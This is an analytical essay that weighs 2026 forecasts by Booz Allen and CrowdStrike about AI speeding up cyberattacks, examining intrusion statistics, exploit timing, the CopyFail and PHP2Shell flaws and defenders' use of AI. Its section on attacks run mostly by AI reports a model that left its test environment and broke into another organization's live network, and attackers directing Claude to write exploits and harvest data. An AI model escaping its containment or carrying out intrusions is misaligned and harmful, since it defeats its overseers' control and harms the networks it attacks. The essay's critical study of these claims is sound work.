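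The change could matter a great deal. Suppose CrowdStrike counted 1,000 hands-on intrusions one year and 1,040 intrusions of both kinds the next, 100 of them automated. Hands-on intrusions would have fallen by 6%, but the published figure would be a 4% rise. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it recounted the earlier year in the new way, which would make the 4% a fair comparison.

CrowdStrike says the plateau was expected and attributes it to attackers now spending more time on complex campaigns. That may be right, but another 27% surge would surely have been taken as support for the warning, so a 4% rise should count at least mildly against the warning.

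Some kinds of intrusion grew much faster. CrowdStrike reported that intrusions beginning with a deceptive phone call doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and that criminals' activity in cloud systems rose 171% over the year. CrowdStrike doesn't attribute either increase mainly to AI.

The number of intrusions is also a poor measure of damage. In May 2026, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls ALTERED SPIDER compromised more than 300 software packages in one day. Its malware used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages automatically, much as worms spread decades before language models. Anyone who installed one of those packages could have become a victim.

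Other large thefts may have required little technology. In Denmark, someone used a small company's legitimate access to the national population register to copy data on 8.8 million people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. An anonymous hacker told the newspaper Politiken that a former employee's leaked password was enough to get in, though nobody has confirmed this.

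Insurers' claims and official incident counts would be a better guide to losses than the number of intrusions. The useful insurance figures are claims per policy and the average cost of a claim, because an insurer that sells more policies will receive more claims. Any count for 2026 made before the year ends will be too low. Spies went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, so many victims of intrusions in the autumn of 2026 won't learn of them until 2027.

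### Exploitation of new flaws

The best 2026 figures concern how soon attackers use a new flaw. For flaws with published exploit code, CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed between January and June came within 48 hours of the code's release. Cerrudo (2026) reported in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* that by November the company was giving a figure of 91%, with the fastest attack after 35 minutes.

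These percentages cover only flaws that were attacked, so they don't mean that a new flaw has a 90% chance of being attacked within two days. They also count time from the release of the exploit code rather than the patch. If the code comes out a week after the patch, a company that patched within three days is safe even from an attacker who needs only 35 minutes.

The increase from 88% to 91% is too small to show a trend, particularly since one figure is a share of exploitation and the other a share of exploited flaws. A comparison with 2025 would be more useful, but CrowdStrike gives none alongside the 88%. It says the pattern "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research", though it expects AI to shorten the time further.

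CrowdStrike's main example dates from December 2025, when the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw called React2Shell and released patches the same day. Two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. In the first four days, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 signs of suspected exploitation at more than 80 victims. In its account of the attacks, CrowdStrike attributes the groups' speed to close monitoring of new disclosures and to tools prepared in advance, and doesn't mention AI.

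Attackers who need two days are faster than organizations that take a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, and they would also have been faster than the previous year's median of 32 days. Defenders were already slower than attackers before 2026, and the available figures don't show how much AI has widened the gap.

### Medairy's prediction

Medairy made a more specific forecast at the RSAC conference on 24 March, eight days after the report came out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026), Medairy said that the most advanced AI models were already finding and weaponizing flaws that had no fix, and that another wave of such attacks would come in the next 30 to 60 days, or by 23 May at the latest. Medairy did not say how many attacks would count as a wave.

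Google reported the case closest to the prediction, which Medairy and Turner later retold. Attackers exploited a zero-day in a widely used web-based system administration tool to bypass two-factor authentication. Google believed the attackers had developed the exploit with AI because the code contained a severity score that a model had apparently invented, and the Python was unusually tidy and full of explanation, like textbook examples.

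Those clues are fairly good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. Medairy and Turner say only that the attack was "recent", so it may or may not have happened before 23 May. They also describe it as one of the first observed examples, which fits badly with Medairy's statement in March that *another* wave was coming.

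The exploit for CopyFail, a flaw in Linux, certainly falls within the period, since a researcher published it on 29 April, 36 days after the forecast. The flaw lets an intruder with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The main Linux code already had a fix, but many of the versions that companies use, such as Ubuntu, did not. According to CrowdStrike, the flaw was allegedly found with the help of AI. Just over 20 hours after disclosure, UMBRAL BISON, a group linked to Belarus, used the exploit at a Ukrainian government organization.

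Attackers exploited CopyFail, a flaw that AI had apparently helped to find, before many victims could patch it, which matches part of the prediction. But UMBRAL BISON didn't need an AI model to do this, because it copied the public exploit and slightly changed the formatting, probably to avoid detection. About 94% of the CopyFail activity that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours was testing, and CrowdStrike's software stopped the remote-control program that UMBRAL BISON tried to run next.

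The prediction was therefore partly true at best. AI-assisted attacks on unpatched flaws did happen in 2026, but two cases, one of them undated, are too few to call a wave.

### The PHP2Shell flaws

The biggest test of the year came in October, after researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An OpenAI project helped them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without logging in.

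Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains how this works. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to its cleanup code. If it was still building a piece of data, the cleanup code treats that piece as complete. An attacker who has placed the right content in memory can use this mistake to run commands. PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years but hadn't considered it urgent.

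The maintainers planned to release patches on 21 October, but details leaked the day before. Somebody may have known earlier, because Amazon later found a 17 October attempt against one of its decoy servers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and eventually millions. Public bodies in several countries took their websites offline as a precaution.

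Very few of these attempts are known to have worked. Sophos withdrew an early report of a successful attack on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attacks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Unit 42 had also linked an early attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but said on 25 October that it couldn't confirm the intruder had got in that way.

By the afternoon of 26 October there were no reports of widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One network of decoys had received more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses, and 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code. Attackers had broken into another researcher's decoys, which the researcher had deliberately made easy targets.

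The same day, the security company Dream reported that an attacker had taken over 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Three of them were in networks that appeared to have links to the US government. The firewalls came from Palo Alto Networks, and their owners had left the management pages open to the internet.

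In one of the US networks, the intruder moved from the firewall to its management server and decrypted a stored password, then listed the accounts in Active Directory and tried passwords on every user. Booz Allen warns about this kind of lateral movement, but Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how long it took. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) describes the campaign as AI-enabled. To gain full control of the firewalls, the attacker combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that, like CopyFail, was allegedly found with AI.

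The damage remained small compared with the number of possible targets. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported more than 22.6 million potentially affected systems on the internet. Attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the website software. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

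The flaws were hard to exploit. Servers normally place code at random positions in memory, so an attacker has to work out where the code is on each target, and a wrong guess can crash the process. According to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), many of the public exploits were "vibe coded" and most did not work reliably on real systems. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many clearly came from people who had used AI without the expertise to make the code work. In this case AI produced many unreliable exploits for defenders to sort through but, as far as anyone knows, few successful attacks.

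The evidence does not show that defenders kept pace, however. About two weeks after the patch, roughly 29 million of 46 million servers, or 63%, were still vulnerable. CISA added the flaws to its list on 26 October, five days after the patch. Under the new three-day deadline for the highest-risk flaws, which was not yet in force, federal agencies would have had until 29 October, 12 days after the first known attempt. Most owners of vulnerable servers escaped because the attack was difficult, and they may not escape if a future flaw is easier to exploit. The security company Trail of Bits says it has a reliable exploit for PHP2Shell but has not released it.

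The victim count may also be too low. One version of the attack reads passwords and keys out of a server's memory without running any code, so it leaves no malicious program for investigators to find. A criminal could keep those passwords for weeks before using or selling them, and by then the victim may no longer connect the intrusion with PHP.

### Attacks run mostly by AI

Booz Allen describes two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI acted largely by itself. In July, according to Booz Allen, an AI model found previously unknown flaws, left its test environment and broke into another organization's live network. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an unnamed Asian country.

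The Hugging Face incident is good evidence of what a model can do, but it began as a test, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals or spies let AI run an attack. The Asian case involved real adversaries, but Booz Allen gives it one sentence and doesn't say whether the attackers got in, how much the tools did without help, or how quickly the defenders responded.

Other evidence suggests that such attacks are becoming more common. Meyers said in September that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the preceding year, and that ransomware groups had begun to use agents. In October, *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) described spies who combined AI with custom malware and stolen credentials. Medairy and Turner also cite OALABS Research, which found that attackers gave Claude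 vague instructions and left it to research exposed systems, write exploits and harvest data.

Even so, the 26 agentic groups make up only about 6% of the more than 290 named adversaries and more than 150 other clusters of activity that CrowdStrike tracks, if all 26 are among them. Like CrowdStrike's 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", the count doesn't show how many attacks the agents ran. The count may also have risen partly because CrowdStrike got better at recognizing agents or looked harder for them.

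CrowdStrike's threat hunters also report that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do. A lead is only something to investigate, though. Companies also increasingly run their own agents, and CrowdStrike's figure doesn't separate customers' agents from attackers'.

Booz Allen tested 18 models for its Cyber Weapon Index, which it published on 2 September. Each model got a machine to attack from and no special tools, and Booz Allen averaged two scores out of 100, one for finding flaws in compiled software and the other for how far the model got through a defended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Grok-4.5 was second with 49. Four models gained control of the whole domain at least sometimes, but only Mythos did so without starting from a stolen password. The ranking is less informative than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 5, which came 15th with a score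 of 13, matched Mythos once Booz Allen gave it a harness, software that connects a model to tools and memory (Constantin, 2026, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*). The index doesn't measure speed, so it can't show whether breakout times are falling. Booz Allen also forecast that within six months most models would be able to complete a whole attack, which anyone with the same test could check in March 2027.

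Senator Mark Warner, citing a briefing by the head of the National Security Agency, said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours during an authorized exercise. A US official confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had identified flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but added that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it. Medairy and Turner report both accounts.

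### Defenders' use of AI

Defenders used the same technology heavily to look for flaws. According to Medairy and Turner, Microsoft found and patched more than 500 flaws with AI tools in a few months of 2026. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners search for flaws, found about 10,000 new ones of high or critical severity in its first month.

Microsoft's number is the more encouraging because the flaws it covers have patches. A flaw that Glasswing has found still needs a patch, which every affected organization then has to install. Medairy and Turner expect clearing the backlog to take two to three years of sustained investment. Publishing a patch shows attackers where to look, and CopyFail and PHP2Shell both came under attack within a day of disclosure. AI can therefore make software safer in the long run while creating more emergencies in the meantime for organizations that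 patch slowly.

Booz Allen's undated slides are less pessimistic about defense than its March warning. In them, the company disputes the idea that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage and says that the advantage goes to "whichever side can operate faster". This is more plausible than a general claim that attackers are winning, but it is harder to prove wrong, because whoever wins can always be called the faster side. It also doesn't explain PHP2Shell very well, since most of those attacks failed even though the attackers were quick and most defenders were slow.

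Booz Allen also reports that deceiving attackers' AI, for instance by feeding it false information, reduced the attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. If that held up on real networks, defenders could gain a lot without responding any faster. But Booz Allen sells defensive AI, and it doesn't publish the number of tests or the attackers' goals.

In Booz Allen's April 2026 survey of more than 100 federal technology and security staff, 79% were very or extremely concerned about adversaries using AI to speed up attacks on their agencies in the following 12 to 18 months. Asked whether AI-powered defenses could keep pace with AI-enabled attacks, 36% said yes, 13% said no and 50% were unsure. Only 6% described their agencies as fully prepared.

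These answers are opinions about the future, so they can't show whether attacks outpaced defenders in 2026. They are also less pessimistic than Booz Allen's summary of them. The gap between concern (79%) and confidence (36%) is 43 points, not the 50 that the summary stresses, and the two aren't opposites, since an official can worry about an attack and still expect to stop it. Among those who had made up their minds, nearly three times as many thought defense could keep up as thought it couldn't.

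By September, Booz Allen was forecasting that AI-enabled attacks would outpace defense in the near term, but that AI would begin to shift the advantage back to defenders within one to two years. It argues that defenders know their own systems and can use AI for detection and patching. Medairy and Turner had warned that many organizations lack this knowledge, with incomplete records of what they own and gaps in what they monitor. The shift may therefore come much later for some defenders than for others.
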